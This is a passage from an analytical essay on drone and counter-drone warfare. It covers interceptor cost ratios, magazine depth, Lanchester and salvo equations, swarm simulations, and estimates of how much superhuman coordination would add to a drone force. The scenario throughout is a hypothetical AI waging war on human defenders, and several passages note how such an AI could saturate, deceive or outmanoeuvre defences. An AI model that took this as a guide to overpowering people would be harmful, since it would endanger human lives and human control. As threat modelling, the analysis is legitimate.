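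Sources disagree about how many Patriots the defenders fired at drones. Livingstone reports that the Pentagon spent hundreds on Shaheds. CSIS finds that American forces rarely did this, though the Gulf states may have done it early on. The Gulf monarchies fired roughly 800 Patriots in the first three days, according to the Moshe Dayan Center, a research institute in Tel Aviv, and Ukrainian advisers in the Gulf criticised them for wasting the missiles on cheap drones. The totals don't show how many Patriots were fired at drones, because 500 ballistic missiles at two interceptors each would account for 1,000. CSIS explains its method and is probably right about the American share. If so, most of the fall in Patriot stocks came from intercepting ballistic missiles, and an attacker with only drones would not have caused it.

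The better evidence on drones comes from the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Kelly Grieco of the Stimson Center, another Washington think tank, estimated that Iran spent $11 million to $27 million on 541 drones. The UAE spent $253 million to $759 million to shoot down 506 of them, according to figures published by Black Country Radio. The usual summary is that the UAE spent $20 to $28 for every dollar Iran spent, which pairs the low estimates with each other and the high ones with each other. Pairing Iran's high estimate with the UAE's low one gives about $9, and the reverse gives about $70. The UAE spent more than Iran in every case, but the range is too wide to plan around a single number.

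American forces had too few cheap interceptors, so they used helicopters and fighters with guns, as well as air-to-air missiles, some of which cost $1 million each. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told Congress, in testimony Livingstone quotes, that the Army then bought 13,000 Merops interceptors in eight days. At $15,000 each, they cost $195 million in total, about the price of 50 Patriot interceptors.

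### The objection from West Point

Peter Mitchell, an American air defence officer, argues in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point that cost-exchange reasoning has gone too far. He accepts that armies cannot keep firing Patriots at $500 drones, but he thinks an interceptor's cost should be compared with the loss it prevents. A $4 million missile is cheap compared with a $2.5 billion destroyer and its crew. In October 2024 Iran fired 200 ballistic missiles at Israel. If a tenth had reached its cities, twenty 750-kilogram warheads would have exploded there, and no cheap weapon could have stopped them.

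Mitchell also argues that the main benefit of air defence is deterring attacks, which price ratios leave out. Enemy bombers stay away from American bases because long-range interceptors would shoot them down. A Ukrainian Patriot crew, for example, destroyed a $350 million Russian radar aircraft 150 kilometres behind the front. On this view, an army that judged the Patriot only by its record against drones might buy too few and then face the attacks that the Patriot had deterred.

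The argument about prevented losses restates the fuller test, so it applies to any attacker. It justifies almost any single shot in defence of a destroyer, but not a plan that relies on such shots, because the ship's value does not protect it once its missiles run out.

The deterrence argument is much weaker against an attacker that has only drones, because it has no pilots to deter and no ballistic missiles for which the defender must reserve interceptors. Mitchell adds that the cheaper layers depend on the long-range systems to detect and track difficult targets, but those systems' radars are better suited to fast, high-flying aircraft than to small, low-flying ones.

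The objection is still partly right. If the defenders gave up their long-range missiles, an AI could switch to large uncrewed bombers that flew above the reach of guns and cheap interceptors and returned to reload. The defenders would also still need to deter other governments, and the AI might capture missiles later. These are reasons to keep a reserve of Patriots, but not to fire them at Shaheds. Mitchell himself wants armies to buy more cheap interceptors for that job.

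### How a cheap defence can still run out

Magazine depth is the number of shots a defender can fire before it must resupply. A defence with a good cost-exchange ratio can still fail if its magazine is shallow. If the defenders start with *M* interceptors, receive *P* a month and use *s* of them on each of *A* attacking drones a month, their stock lasts

*M* ÷ (*s* × *A* − *P*) months

as long as they use interceptors faster than they receive them.

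The Army's 13,000 Merops interceptors have a favourable cost ratio of 0.9, but the stock could run out quickly. The Owl Insight newsletter counted 6,421 long-range drones in Russia's attacks on Ukraine in November 2026. Firing two interceptors at each would use 12,842 a month, so the stock would last about a month without resupply, or about seven weeks with 5,000 new interceptors a month. Against the hidden force of 54,000 drones in the previous section, launching 1,441 a night, it would run out on the fifth night, before most of the drones had been launched.

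The interceptors also have to be in the right place. If the Army spread its 13,000 interceptors evenly over 100 bases, each base would have 130, enough for 65 drones at two per drone. An attacker that sent 200 drones to one base would exhaust that base's supply while the other 12,870 interceptors sat unused. The brigade in the Middle East could move its Coyotes around because the attacks were small and nobody was attacking its supply flights.

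Production rate matters more as a war goes on. Inside Unmanned Systems gives the example of a defender that faces 5,000 drones a month and builds 1,000 missiles a month, each with a 95% chance of a kill. The missiles stop 950 drones and let 4,050 through. A defender that built 10,000 interceptor drones a month, each with a 40% chance of a kill, could stop up to 4,000.

Patriots are closer to the excellent missiles in this example. The United States and its allies fired at least 1,700 in five weeks, while factories build about 600 a year, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Scaling Patriot Production* (2026). The manufacturer plans to reach 2,000 a year, but more money now would do little to speed up restocking. According to Park's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*, the 3,203 Patriots in the 2027 budget request will not start to arrive until May 2029, and the stock will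 take three years or more to recover.

Interceptor drones are much quicker to buy, but they need trained pilots. Ukraine does not have enough pilots for interceptors that fly at around 300 kilometres an hour, according to an analyst quoted in Inside Unmanned Systems. Interceptors without pilots are unusable until software can steer them through the final approach. Part of a stockpile can also become obsolete before anyone fires it, because Russia is building jet-powered drones to outrun the cheap interceptors (Aris, 2026, *Russia builds 3,000 jet-powered Geran-4 drones a month to outrun Ukraine's interceptors*).

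Attackers also lose capacity as they fight. Iran's drone launches fell by 83% within a week and its ballistic missile launches by 90%, which CSIS gives as the reason American interceptor use declined. The defenders' stocks lasted partly because the attack weakened so soon. Whether the Iranian case applies to an AI depends first on whether the AI could sustain its opening rate of launches.

### Lasers and microwaves

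Lasers and high-power microwaves seem to avoid this cost problem because they use electricity instead of ammunition. The American manufacturer AeroVironment claims its latest laser costs under $5 a shot, according to Inside Unmanned Systems. A $5 shot against a $35,000 drone gives a cost ratio of about 0.0001.

Time, rather than the price per shot, limits how many drones a laser can destroy. The beam has to stay on one spot for several seconds, known as the dwell time, to do enough damage, and then the laser has to turn to the next target. Suppose a laser can reach 5 kilometres and needs five seconds to burn a drone and two to turn. A Shahed-136 flies at about 185 kilometres an hour and crosses that distance in 97 seconds, so the laser can destroy 13 before the next one arrives. If fog or dust cuts the range to 2 kilometres, it can destroy five.

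Directed-energy weapons have a poor record in the field so far. The Pentagon spent $3.3 billion on them over ten years without bringing a system into full service, according to Pettyjohn and Campbell. Soldiers who received four 50-kilowatt lasers in the Middle East in 2024 found them cumbersome and ineffective. Israel, however, has successfully used its 100-kilowatt Iron Beam in combat. That laser has a range of about 6 miles.

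Leonidas, an American microwave weapon, disabled 49 drones in a single engagement in August 2025, according to Inside Unmanned Systems. Each shot costs very little, but the equipment is expensive. The US Army spent about $80 million on a programme that delivered four prototypes, or roughly $20 million each including development. A large airbase needs several of these weapons because their range is so short. Pettyjohn and Campbell consider them suited to drones lighter than a Shahed, and expect China to shield at least some of its drones against them.

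Raytheon, which makes the Coyote, has tried to overcome the weapon's short range by flying it out to meet the attackers. In February 2026, one of its reusable Coyotes disabled several swarms in an Army exercise and returned. If such an interceptor cost $150,000 and survived ten flights, stopping two drones on each, it would cost $7,500 per drone stopped. That would compare well with the price of a Shahed but poorly with that of a $500 FPV drone.

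## Calculating the outcome of a swarm attack

Prices and stocks determine how long a defence can last, but whether it survives a particular attack depends on how many drones arrive together and how many the defenders can stop in time. Analysts calculate this with two families of equations. Lanchester models describe forces that wear each other down continuously, while salvo equations describe a burst of missiles or drones, some of which the defence stops before they hit. The two can give very different results for the same forces, so anyone judging the outcome first has to decide which kind of fight it is.

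### Continuous fighting

Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, published his laws during the First World War. J. V. Chase, an American naval officer, had worked out the more famous of them for gunfire between warships in 1902, but his paper stayed secret until 1972, according to *The Value of Warship Attributes in Missile Combat* (Hughes, 1992).

Suppose two forces have *A* and *B* armed drones that can shoot and survive to shoot again. Each drone in the first force destroys *α* enemies a minute, and each drone in the second destroys *β*. If every drone can reach every enemy and switches targets as soon as one is out of action, the losses are

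*dA/dt* = −*βB* and *dB/dt* = −*αA*

Dividing one equation by the other removes time and leaves *αA dA* = *βB dB*. Adding this up from the start of the fight, when the forces number *A*₀ and *B*₀, gives the square law:

*α*(*A*₀² − *A*²) = *β*(*B*₀² − *B*²)

The first force wins a fight to the finish if *αA*₀² is larger than *βB*₀². Because numbers are squared and effectiveness is not, a side outnumbered two to one needs drones four times as effective to be evenly matched, and a side outnumbered ten to one needs drones a hundred times as effective.

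Chase used the law to show the advantage of concentrating force. In his example, eight ships meet eight identical enemy ships, one of which is temporarily masked and can't fight. The eight destroy the other seven and still have the equivalent of √(64 − 49), or 3.9 ships. They then destroy the last one and finish with the equivalent of 3.7.

The linear law applies when extra numbers cannot gang up. In one-to-one duels, the surplus drones have to wait their turn. It also applies when both sides fire blindly into an area, because a larger force fires more shots but also gives the enemy more to hit. Both loss rates are then proportional to *A* × *B*, which cancels in the division:

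*α*(*A*₀ − *A*) = *β*(*B*₀ − *B*)

Here a side outnumbered ten to one needs drones only ten times as effective.

Interceptor drones that ram their targets roughly follow the linear law, since each successful hit removes one drone from each side. If 50 interceptors that never miss meet 100 attackers, 50 attackers remain. Reusable drones with guns are closer to following the square law. Under that law, 100 of them would beat 50 identical drones and have about 87 left. Better target assignment would bring a real fight closer to the square law, because drones would waste fewer shots on targets that others had already destroyed.

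In many fights, only one side can aim at individual targets. A drone crew hidden in a wood can aim at the vehicles it sees, while the enemy can only shell the wood. Armstrong's *Salvo Combat With Area Fire* describes a naval version modelled by Mahon, in which ships fire at the general area of missile trucks concealed ashore. The hidden side loses more crews the more densely it packs them into the wood, so adding crews helps it less than adding guns helps the exposed side.

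### Drones that arrive together

Lanchester's laws suit bullets and shells, which do a little damage at a time and can't be shot down. Missiles do much more damage per hit, and defenders can intercept them. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *punching combats equations* (1991), Jeffrey Cares, a student of Hughes, formulated a law of salvo warfare in which salvoes are separate pulses of combat power, and the damage depends on how much of each pulse gets past the defence.

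Hughes, a naval researcher at the US Naval Postgraduate School in California, wrote the salvo equations as

*ΔB* = (*αA* − *b*₃*B*) ÷ *b*₁ and *ΔA* = (*βB* − *a*₃*A*) ÷ *a*₁

- *A* and *B* are the numbers of units, such as ships, on the two sides.
- *α* and *β* are the numbers of well-aimed missiles that each unit of A and of B fires in one salvo. (In Lanchester's laws the same letters stood for kills per minute.)
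- *a*₃ and *b*₃ are the numbers of well-aimed incoming missiles that each unit of A and of B can destroy.
- *a*₁ and *b*₁ are the numbers of hits that put one unit of A and of B out of action.
- *ΔA* and *ΔB* are the numbers of units that each side loses to the other's salvo. They cannot be less than zero or more than the whole force.

Hughes counts ships put out of action rather than sunk because sinking a ship takes two to four times as much ordnance. The same calculation gives the number sunk if *b*₁ is the number of hits needed to sink a ship. In a drone attack from distant launchers, only the first equation matters, and *αA* is the number of well-aimed drones that arrive.

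Suppose five ships can each stop ten drones, and each ship sinks after two hits. If 50 drones arrive, the ships stop them all. If the attacker sends 20% more, for a total of 60, ten get through, which is enough to hit each ship twice and sink all five.

The result is this sharp because Hughes's model subtracts a fixed number of interceptions from the attack. No drone hits until the defenders have used every shot they have time for, and after that every well-aimed drone hits. A defence that always stopped 90% of the drones would have no such threshold. It would let through five drones out of 50, enough to sink two and a half ships, and six out of 60, enough to sink three. Real defences combine both patterns, because interceptors sometimes miss even when there is plenty of time, and a gun or laser can engage only a limited number of targets per minute.

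The outcome also depends on the ships' staying power, meaning the number of hits they can take. These five can stop 50 drones but absorb only ten hits between them, so an attack by 50 drones would cause no losses and ten more would sink all five. If each ship could take ten hits, the attacker would need 100 drones to sink them all. Hughes calls weak staying power a root cause of instability in modern naval combat, and he again lists instability among his main conclusions in the published version of the work, *A salvo model of warships in missile combat* (Hughes, 1995). Aircraft shelters give an airbase similar staying power, and spare transformers do the same for a city.

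The timing of an attack can matter more than the total number of drones. Four waves of 25 drones, 100 in total, would sink nothing if they came far enough apart for the crews to recover and reload. But if some drones in a wave get through, they weaken the defence against the next wave. A first wave of 54 would sink two ships. The three remaining ships could stop only 30 drones in a second wave of 54, and the 24 that got through would be four times the number needed to sink all three.

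The ships also have to be close enough to protect one another. If each can defend only itself, 12 drones sent at one ship will sink it, because it can stop only ten and the other two will hit. The ships' combined defence would stop all 12.

Hughes adds further multipliers between 0 and 1 for scouting, alertness and training. Small changes in these can determine whether an attack crosses the threshold. If surprise cuts the crews' performance to 80%, the ships stop 40 drones instead of 50, so an attack of 50, which would otherwise sink none of them, sinks all five. If poor scouting means that only 80% of 60 attacking drones are well aimed, alert crews can stop all 48 that arrive on target.

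### How chance blurs the threshold

The number of drones a crew can stop varies from one attack to the next. *A Stochastic Salvo Model for Naval Surface Combat* (Armstrong, 2005) replaces the fixed numbers in Hughes's equations with random ones. In one case, identical ships each fire eight attacking and three defensive missiles per salvo. Each missile has a 68% chance of working, and it takes three hits on average to put a ship out of action. The fixed equations predict that two fleets of six ships destroy each other, and that a fleet of seven is certain to beat a fleet of six. In the random version, a fleet facing six ships has a 19% chance of outright victory if it has six ships and a 67% chance if it has seven.

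The same method applies to the five ships. Suppose each ship has time for 20 shots, and each shot has an even chance of stopping a drone. Each ship still stops ten drones on average, but the total now varies from one attack to the next.

| Drones arriving | Ships sunk, fixed numbers | Chance that none sinks | Chance that all five sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0 | 90% | under 1% |
| 50 | 0 | 62% | 3% |
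| 55 | 2.5 | 24% | 18% |
| 60 | 5 | 4% | 54% |
| 65 | 5 | under 1% | 86% |
| 70 | 5 | under 1% | 98% |

The chance of losing a ship now rises gradually over a range of about 25 drones instead of jumping at a single threshold. A defender who relied on the fixed numbers would expect to be safe against 50 drones, but would lose at least one ship in more than a third of such attacks. An attacker who relied on them and sent 60 drones would fail nearly half the time.

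This kind of chance matters less in large battles, because good and bad luck average out. With 100 times as many ships, shots and drones, the defence would stop 5,000 drones on average, and the actual number would rarely differ from that by more than 100. The threshold would be nearly as sharp as in the fixed version.

That holds only if the shots succeed or fail independently. Armstrong's *A verification study of the stochastic salvo combat model* checked the model's equations against detailed simulations of 486 scenarios. The equations generally performed very well, even for small battles, but became less accurate when the missiles' results were correlated. Correlation seems likely when weapons share software. If all the interceptors run the same guidance program, a new decoy or a patch of fog may defeat most of them at once, and adding more interceptors won't average out those failures.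 An AI's drones could have the same weakness if they are all copies of one design.

Chance also favours whichever side would lose on average. Armstrong concludes that a stronger fleet should balance attack and defence and fight under predictable conditions, while a weaker fleet should concentrate on either attack or defence and seek situations where the result is uncertain. Human defenders who expected to face more drones than they could stop would therefore have reason to gamble on untried weapons and unusual tactics.

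### What simulated swarms add

Neither set of equations includes movement, although drones can swerve around their pursuers and pursuers can choose where to intercept them. Two studies from early 2026, with authors at the Naval Postgraduate School, simulated these movements drone by drone.

*Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (Clark, Mudrik and colleagues, March 2026) simulates one swarm attacking a valuable site and another defending it. The defenders fly towards the centre of the attacking swarm, while the attackers head for the site and steer around any defender that comes close. Each drone shoots at its nearest enemy, and its chance of a kill falls smoothly with distance. In one run, 40 attackers met 40 defenders with identical weapons. The attackers spread out around the defenders, which had to turn and chase them. The attackers destroyed every defender and the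 site.

After running many combinations of numbers, ranges and rates of fire, Clark and colleagues found that a single quantity predicts the result. They call it the effective size of the attacking swarm:

effective size = *K* × attackers × (attackers' rate of fire ÷ defenders' rate of fire)^0.6

*K* depends on the range of the weapons. The defenders succeed when they number about twice the attackers' effective size. Doubling the number of attackers doubles that effective size, but doubling their rate of fire raises it by only about 50%.

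Rate of fire is therefore a poor substitute for numbers. A side outnumbered ten to one would need 10^(1/0.6), or roughly 46 times, the enemy's rate of fire to offset the difference. That lies between the 10 of the linear law and the 100 of the square law. (The square law corresponds to a power of 0.5, so these swarms behave fairly much as Lanchester would have expected.)

A 46-fold advantage is hard to get because of physical limits. The laser in the previous section spent five of every seven seconds burning its target and the other two turning to the next one, so a perfect controller that eliminated the turning time would raise its rate of fire by only 40%. Faster thinking helps most where people are the bottleneck, for example when one crew has to approve every shot.

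Range has a much larger effect than rate of fire. As long as the defenders' range is at least about 60% of the attackers', *K* is roughly 5 × *e*^(−1.8 × *r*), where *r* is the defenders' range divided by the attackers'. With equal ranges and rates of fire, *K* is 0.83, so stopping 50 attackers takes about 83 defenders. If the defenders' weapons reach twice as far as the attackers', 14 are enough. To get the same benefit from rate of fire alone, the defenders would have to shoot 20 times as fast.

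Clark and colleagues suggest using the formula to choose between two designs for drones defending against 50 attackers. One design fires twice as fast as the attackers but has only two-thirds of their range, and the other matches the attackers in both. Working through the example shows that the defender would need about 99 of the fast-firing drones or 83 of the longer-ranged ones. The longer-ranged drone is therefore the better buy unless each one costs at least 20% more.

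When the range of the defenders' weapons falls below a critical value, the effective size of the attacking swarm jumps by a factor of 10 to 100. (Elsewhere the paper gives the rise as two to three orders of magnitude.) No input changes suddenly, so the jump comes from how the two swarms move. Clark and colleagues think it is related to the distance at which attackers start to swerve, which they did not vary. Defenders whose weapons have a shorter range than that would rarely get a good shot. If that is right, an AI could push a defence below the critical range without any new weapon, by detecting interceptors earlier and keeping its drones farther away from them, though the detours would use extra fuel and time.

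These numbers come from one set of simulated rules. Clark and colleagues do not claim to have found universal laws and have not tested the results against real drones. In another of their scenarios, where the attackers scatter and the defenders chase them, the effective size of the *defending* swarm grows as the 1.5 power of its numbers. The finding that range can matter more than rate of fire is probably more reliable than the figure of 46.

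The other study shows how easily a plausible model can be wrong. In February, Walton, Kaminer and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control*, had a computer search for the best flight paths for the defenders. They then looked for the smallest number of defenders that would almost certainly save a site from 50 attackers. They tried three ways of handling losses:

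| How the model treats a defender that is probably destroyed | Defenders needed if attackers have 10% more range | Defenders needed if defenders have 10% more range |
|---|---|---|
| It goes on repelling attackers as before | 21 | 21 |
| Its influence fades as its chance of survival falls | 52 | 37 |
| Its influence ends when its chance of survival drops to 50% | 65 | 30 |

When the attackers have the longer range, the simplest model's estimate of how many defenders are needed is less than half that of the other models. The estimate is too low because the simulated attackers keep swerving to avoid defenders that are almost certainly dead, so the computer uses those defenders as a barrier. Walton and colleagues call this error "ghost herding". The simplest model also gives the same answer whichever side has the better weapons, which is another reason for planners to distrust it.

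To check the models, Walton and colleagues ran 200 simulations of 2,066 attackers against 200 defenders, with drones shot down at random. The two better models came close to the average result, while the simplest greatly overestimated the site's chance of survival. But the better models' estimates of how many defenders are needed still differ by 13 in one case and seven in the other, and neither model always gives the higher number. Walton and colleagues warn that none of these numbers is a calibrated estimate of the force required.

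In the second model, reversing a 10% range advantage cuts the requirement by 29%, from 52 to 37. Clark's formula also gives 29%. Their agreement is only weak confirmation, because the two studies share authors and make similar assumptions about how drones move.

One of those assumptions, that the attackers avoid defenders, favours the defence because it lets defenders herd them away from the target. Survival matters less for drones on a one-way mission, and an AI that noticed the herding could order them to fly straight on. That would make them easier to shoot, but the defenders could no longer herd them. Walton and colleagues also assume that the defenders know, or can estimate, how the attacking swarm coordinates, but that knowledge might soon be out of date against a superhuman opponent.

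### When to mass and when to disperse

Lanchester's square law implies that a force should concentrate, while salvo equations imply that it should disperse, because one large salvo can destroy everything gathered in one place. Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, argues that commanders now need to do both, at different times.

Davis, a US Army colonel with a background in special operations, treats cheap drones as salvoes. An army approaching the enemy has to cross what the analyst Jack Watling calls the "zone of contestation", where each side can find and hit the other. A large formation there sets off more sensors and attracts more drones, so Davis advises units to spread out. Once they have suppressed the enemy's sensors and strike weapons around an objective, Lanchester's logic applies again, and they should mass quickly to take the objective. They then have to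 disperse before the enemy recovers, because an infantry company that stays together on the ground it has won may be destroyed.

Davis illustrates the danger with a tank advancing on a single FPV operator. The operator, who flies one drone at a time, can attack six times before the tank comes within range to fire back. Even then, the crew has to find the operator, who may be in a trench or a building.

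The argument for dispersal is convincing for troops and vehicles that the enemy has trouble finding, but weaker for anything that depends on shared air defence. With the five ships, dispersal reduces the number of drones needed to sink one ship from 52 to 12. It helps only if the attacker can't find the scattered ships or has to use many more drones to look for them. The planners in the Mindanao exercise had the same difficulty.

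The value of dispersal depends on how well the attacker can see. Davis doubts that attackers will ever see the whole battlefield, because weather, electronic warfare and deception will still hide things. He adds that decoys now need a convincing heat and radio signature as well as the right shape. If an AI combined sensor data better than any human staff, it would find more of what defenders had dispersed, and dispersal would protect them less. The AI would also avoid much of Davis's dilemma itself, because its launchers could stay far apart while its drones gathered over the target for a few minutes.

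Davis's sharp division between salvoes and continuous fire is also questionable. Thousands of FPV drones arriving one after another along a front every day resemble a stream of shells more than a salvo. Lanchester models may describe a month of that fighting fairly well, even if salvo equations are better for a single night's attack on a power station.

### What the equations leave out

Defenders have to detect drones before they can shoot at them, but the basic equations assume that every drone has already been detected. Hughes's scouting multiplier only partly solves this problem, because someone has to choose its value. If microphones and radars miss a third of the drones, crews may lose ships even if they have shots to spare.

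Terrain matters much more on land than at sea, and it could help either side depending on the place. According to Hughes, the square law fits land battles badly, largely because defenders fight from prepared positions that make each of them more effective. But hills and buildings hide low-flying drones until they are close, which gives defenders less time to shoot.

Fire also frightens people and pins them down. Hughes notes that armies often win on land by suppressing or controlling the enemy without killing many of them. Equations that count only losses leave this out, which probably makes human defenders look stronger than they are, because crews may stop firing long before they run out of interceptors, while drones will keep attacking. But people can also fight on after losses that would be decisive in the equations, as Ukraine did.

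Lanchester's basic model also has no resupply. It describes two isolated forces without reinforcements, as *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) points out. To model a longer campaign, analysts have to add magazine depth separately. If each of the five ships carries enough interceptors to stop 40 drones, together they can defeat four waves of 50. A fifth wave of only ten drones will then sink them all unless a supply ship reaches them first.

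Even a suitable equation needs inputs that nobody has in advance. Hughes describes a 1990 thesis by T. R. Beall that tested simple equations against historical sea battles. The equations reproduced the main results when Beall entered what had happened, including which ships fired, for how long and how often they hit. Without that information, no model, however detailed, could have predicted the battles. No such record exists for a war with a superhuman AI, so a judge should try a range of values and see which of them change the outcome.

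Finally, the basic equations treat each side's abilities as constant, but both sides learn. Suppose the five ships can stop 50 drones at first and improve by 10% a month, while an AI starts by attacking with 40 drones and increases that number by 15% a month. No drones get through for five months. In the sixth month, the attack exceeds the defence and does enough damage to sink about two ships. By the eighth, it is large enough to sink all five, even if the defenders have replaced their earlier losses.

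## Estimating what superhuman control adds to a force

The same drones do more damage under better control, and a superhuman AI would presumably control them better than any human staff. "Perfect coordination" is too vague to put a number on, but most of it comes down to five abilities that can be estimated separately:

- assignment, so that no two drones go after a target that needs only one;
- reassignment, so that when a drone fails, another takes over its target at once;
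- timing, so that drones from different places arrive together;
- deception, so that the defenders waste shots on decoys;
- piloting, so that each drone is more likely to reach its target and hit it.

### Assigning and reassigning targets

Suppose 100 drones attack 100 targets, every drone hits what it aims at, and one hit per target is enough. If each drone picks its target at random, the chance that none of them picks a given target is (1 − 1/100)^100, or about 37%, so the drones hit about 63 targets. With *k* drones per target, the share hit is about 1 − *e*^(−*k*), which reaches 95% when *k* is three. Random choice therefore takes about 300 drones to hit 95 targets. Perfect assignment takes 95, so in this case better assignment reduces the number of drones needed by at most a factor of about three. To hit 99% of the targets, the factor is between four and five.

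Few forces are this wasteful. A planner with a list of power stations can already send each drone to a different one. Duplication is more likely when many FPV crews hunt for vehicles along the same stretch of front.

Real drones also miss, break down or get shot down. The table gives the number of drones needed per target to hit 95% of the targets.

| Chance that a drone hits | Random choice | Even shares, fixed in advance | Instant reassignment |
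|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 6.0 | 4.4 | 1.9 |
| 10% | 30 | 28 | 9.5 |

When most drones fail, every target needs many drones, so a fixed plan is hardly better than choosing targets at random, and nearly all the gain comes from reassignment. In each row, the two abilities together give a roughly threefold gain.

But reassignment works only if later drones can learn what earlier ones hit, which requires communications that jamming may cut. The drones also have to arrive one after another, which takes time, so an attacker can't get the full benefit of both reassignment and simultaneous arrival in the same attack.

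The best measurements of what assignment is worth come from the defending side. Allen (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Drone Swarm Defense*, simulated interceptor drones for MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre that works for the US military. In each run, 10 to 16 interceptors protected four to eight sites from 8 to 12 intruders, which swerved at random moments. The interceptors were never outnumbered, and a defence succeeded only if it stopped every intruder. Allen compared three sets of tactics:

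- Each interceptor chased the nearest intruder. The defence stopped 80% of intruders on average but succeeded in only 14.6% of runs.
- A central planner spread the interceptors so that, as far as possible, every intruder had a pursuer. Success rose to 94.6%.
- The planner also used game theory, steering the interceptors on the assumption that the intruders would make their own best moves. Success rose to 96.8%.

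The last step, to game theory, cut the failure rate from 5.4% to 3.2%. Allen ran the second and third tactics from the same 500 random starting positions and calculated a 99.9% probability that game theory was better in this setting. Against intruders that did not swerve, game theory raised the success rate only from 95.8% to 96.6%.

Almost all of the improvement came from spreading out the interceptors, a standard assignment problem that free software can solve, so neither side needs a superhuman AI for it. The more sophisticated steering matters mainly when even one attacker getting through would be a disaster.

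The simulation also favored the defenders, which saw every drone, had perfect communications and flew faster than the intruders. A superhuman attacker would react to the defenders, but the simulated intruders never did, and Allen has not yet tested the tactics against intruders that do.

### Timing and deception

In the interview with Rodriguez, Scharre listed simultaneous attack from several directions among a swarm's main advantages but gave no figures. No one seems to have published measurements of how much better a machine would be than people at timing or deception, though simple examples give an idea of the limits.

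Suppose a defence can stop ten drones a minute and 100 attack. If they arrive evenly over ten minutes, none gets through. If human planners can compress the arrivals into four minutes, 60 get through. Perfect timing could add at most another 40, or about 1.7 times as many in total. The human planners' larger gain takes little more than arithmetic with speeds and distances. An AI's advantage would be in correcting for wind and losses while hundreds of drones are in the air.

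Decoys help most when an attack is only slightly larger than the defence can handle. Suppose a defence can stop 50 drones, and an attacker has $2.1 million to spend on armed drones at $35,000 each and decoys at $10,000 each. If the attacker buys only armed drones, it gets 60, and ten get through. If half are decoys, the same money buys about 93 drones, and about 22 armed ones get through if the defenders can't tell them apart. If the AI could trick the defenders into shooting every decoy first, about 43 would. In this case, ordinary decoys roughly double the number of armed drones that get through, and perfect deception could at most double it again.

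With $3.5 million, the attacker could buy 100 armed drones and get 50 through. Mixing in the same share of ordinary decoys would raise that only to about 53.

### Piloting, and what contests with people have measured

In August 2020, DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a contest in simulated air combat. An AI built by Heron Systems, a small company, flew an F-16 against an experienced Air Force pilot and won 5–0 (DARPA, *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis*, 2020). The pilot had watched the earlier rounds and tried evasive manoeuvres, but never fired a shot (Center for Public Integrity, *Machine beats man in air combat simulations*).

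The contest favored the AI. It had trained on 4 billion simulated dogfights and had faster reactions than the human pilot, according to *AI Versus Ace*, and the aircraft carried only guns. The pilot flew with a virtual-reality headset and a joystick. The AI also had perfect information, which no pilot has in a real war, according to The Next Web's *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight*. DARPA officials thought AI still had a long way to go before pilots would hand over the controls in combat, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation* (2020). In 2023, DARPA and the Air Force flew an AI-controlled X-62A, a modified F-16, against a crewed F-16. When they announced the tests in 2024, they did not say who won.

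Real-time strategy games come closer to command, because players manage an economy and many units at once without seeing everything the enemy does. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two professional StarCraft II players 5–0 each in matches shown in January 2019. It could see every visible part of the map at once, while the humans had to move a camera around. One of the professionals then beat a version that also had to use a camera, although that version had trained for less time. The 5–0 scores probably exaggerated AlphaStar's skill, but later in 2019, with a camera and limits on how fast it could act, it still ranked above 99.8% of active human players.

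A University of Zurich drone called Swift won several physical races against champions in 2022, but it had learned to estimate its position with the help of a motion-tracking system. *On Your Own* (2025) shows how much such help can matter. Its racing drone outperformed professional pilots in an arena with tracking equipment, but was only competitive with a champion in one without it.

*MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone from Delft University of Technology that raced without such help, using only one camera and its own motion sensors. In April 2025, it won a knockout tournament against three human world champions in Abu Dhabi, flying two laps of an 11-gate indoor course. DeGeurin (2026), in *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record*, calls this the first AI victory over a human pilot in an international race.

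The drone's best official time was 16.59 seconds, while the fastest human time in the knockout rounds was 19.14. But none of the three champions recorded a finishing time in the heats against the drone, and neither side recorded one in the final, so crashes probably mattered as much as speed. The team had also trained slower, safer controllers. The most reliable of these completed 88% of its 43 flights, but its best time was about 23 seconds, within the human champions' range of 19 to 24.

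*Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* (Dajani, 2026) reports that Minchan Kim, a South Korean pilot, won the next final, in January 2026, beating the Technology Innovation Institute's AI 5–4. The AI flew faster laps but, unlike Kim, could not recover from mistakes. In the last heat, it clipped a gate and was out. In a race between four AI drones on the same day, two hit gates almost immediately, a third flew off course, and only one finished cleanly. The air disturbed by one drone can upset another's sensors, and any controller of a dense swarm would have to solve this problem.

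None of these contests measured the chance of hitting the target, which matters most in a one-way attack. The human hit rate also limits how much better piloting can add. If human pilots hit with a quarter of their drones, perfect piloting can at most quadruple the number of hits, and if they already hit with half, it can at most double it.

### A rough total

These factors overlap, so multiplying them would exaggerate the total. A better method is to compare how many drones two complete forces need for the same job. Suppose a human-run force hits with a quarter of its drones and divides them evenly among its targets in advance. It needs about 10.5 drones per target to hit 95% of the targets. If an AI doubles the hit rate to a half, its force needs 4.4 drones per target when they arrive together, or 1.9 when they arrive in sequence and the AI reassigns them instantly. On these assumptions,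 superhuman control reduces the number of drones needed by a factor of between 2.4 and 5.5. Even if every AI-directed drone hit, the factor would be about 11.

The hit rates are invented, so a judge should replace them with the best figures for the forces involved. Better timing and deception would add to the total near the point of saturation, but not much elsewhere.

A factor of two to six would decide a war between forces of similar size. It would not be enough for an AI outnumbered ten to one, even under Lanchester's linear law. Faster control alone would help even less in swarms like those Clark and colleagues simulated.

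### Whether skill can replace material

The analysis so far assumes that the AI only does what people do, more efficiently. It might also find plans that nobody else would think of, and it is harder to set an upper limit on how much those would add. The clearest evidence on how far better plans can make up for missing material comes from chess, where a stronger player can give "odds" by starting without some pieces.

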